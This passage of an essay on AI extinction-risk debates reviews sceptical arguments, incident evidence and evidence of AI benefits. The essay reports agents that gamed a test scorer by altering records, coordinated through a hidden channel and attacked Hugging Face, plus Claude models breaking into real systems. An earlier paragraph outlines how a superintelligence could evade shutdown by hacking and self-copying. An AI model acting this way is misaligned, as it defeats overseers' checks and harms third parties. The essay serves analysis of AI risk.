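
Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction causes these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is always fixed, since worry about extreme risks can draw attention to other risks, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs.

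The claim that there is no evidence that warnings about AI attract investment goes too far, since much of Anthropic's early money came from Bankman-Fried's companies. California's legislature had also passed the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. But even if these warnings attract investment or distract from other problems, that doesn't show whether the danger is real.

According to the **argument from human frailty**, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation. On this view, we already have reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce the risk of extinction. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

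Swoboda and colleagues object that people may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also doubt that every disaster would involve a failing, since researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous. A defender could count the lack of coordination as a failing too, but then any technological disaster would involve human frailty, and the premise wouldn't help us decide what to do.

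According to the **checkpoints argument**, a superintelligence could destroy humanity only if people first built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy and let it reach dangerous weapons. They could stop at any of these points, or switch the system off. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice such a threat and turn the computers off.

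Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could gain resources and weapons by hacking, copy itself elsewhere and prepare for attempts to shut it down. They find stopping earlier more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023.

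Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining superintelligence as something that far exceeds people in almost every field, including persuasion and planning. A sceptic can accept that definition and still doubt that cleverness alone would overcome shortages of chips, electricity and factories. The short pauses of 2026 also show that companies can slow down a little, though none has agreed to stop.

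Answering these three arguments does not show that AI is likely to kill everyone. Swoboda and colleagues chose arguments that are popular in the media, and a sceptic could use better ones, such as those in Thorstad's academic papers.

### Evidence of danger

Schmidt's question got a partial answer in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know they were doing it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

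The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

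Within hours they had worked out how to generate the hidden codes without breaking in. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records, and one agent handed out assignments to many of the others. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

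This supports parts of the basic argument for AI risk concern. The agents pursued a goal OpenAI did not intend, getting a passing score by any means, and worked together to defeat a check on their behaviour. But the goal was modest, and they seldom targeted human overseers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Someone who regards AI as a normal technology could blame a badly built test and a badly isolated network. The incident should raise a reader's estimate of the danger, but cheating on a test falls far short of disempowering humanity.

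Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the low rate is only mildly reassuring.

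The agents' messages exist whatever METR's investigators believe, and OpenAI itself confirmed the attack. Both facts count against a suspicion critics might have, that investigators such as Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, saw what their community expects to see. OpenAI's control over the investigation was a more obvious source of bias, in the opposite direction. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information, and METR had to rely largely on AI models to read the transcripts. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that nobody should call such a report independent. These restrictions are a good reason to suspect that the report left things out, but not to doubt the embarrassing findings that OpenAI let through.

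METR's reviewers have also reached reassuring conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-driven research had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

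People who would raise the alarm whatever the facts would probably not have agreed with Anthropic twice. METR needs companies' goodwill to get access, which might soften its conclusions, but Gebru and Torres allege a different bias. If the reviewers are right, the belief that present systems could already destroy humanity is false. Their explanation is less reassuring about future systems, because capabilities are growing quickly.

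### Evidence of benefit

The evidence for industry optimism is strongest in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024. In 2025 they scored 35, enough for a gold medal. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is far harder than contest questions. A computer has checked that proof line by line, so its correctness does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

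In medicine, Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI in breast screening with more than 105,000 women in Sweden. They reported in 2025 that radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than radiologists working in the usual way, and did 44% fewer readings. These differences are large, but finding more cancers does not by itself show how many lives the system saves.

Studies of programmers are less consistent. In field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues gave some developers GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and found that they completed about 26% more tasks. But in a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Both studies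 tested tools much weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures are out of date, but they are still a reason to measure finished work instead of relying on users' impressions.

These studies are therefore strong evidence that AI can do valuable intellectual work. They are only modest evidence that it will make most people better off, as Andreessen and Altman promise, because none of them examines who receives the gains.

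Both camps also want to know how much AI is speeding up its own development, since rapid self-improvement could bring the abundance or the danger sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed this question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

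### Is general AI a scientific project?

Gebru and Torres's critique relies on their doubt that building AGI is a proper scientific or engineering project. Ideology is a natural explanation for why so many people pursue AGI if the goal makes no scientific sense, but researchers have an ordinary reason to continue if they are making measurable progress towards it.

The results of 2026 make it much harder to dismiss the goal as fantasy. A machine that only appeared to reason could hardly have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Hugging Face agents also showed a wide range of abilities, although their work benefited no one. When OpenAI gave them a hacking test, they read a research paper, ran experiments, divided up the work and recruited volunteers.

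Critics can fairly reply that without an agreed definition of AGI, nobody can say how close it is. That is a problem for executives who announce when it will arrive, but a field can make progress without an agreed definition of its subject, as biology has even though biologists still disagree about how to define life.

Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when they argue that engineers cannot properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test it was running, and Anthropic could show METR's reviewers little reason to think its models were safe, except that they were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Regulators would not approve a passenger aircraft on this kind of assurance. Yudkowsky would agree, and on this point the 2026 evidence supports him and Gebru against the companies.
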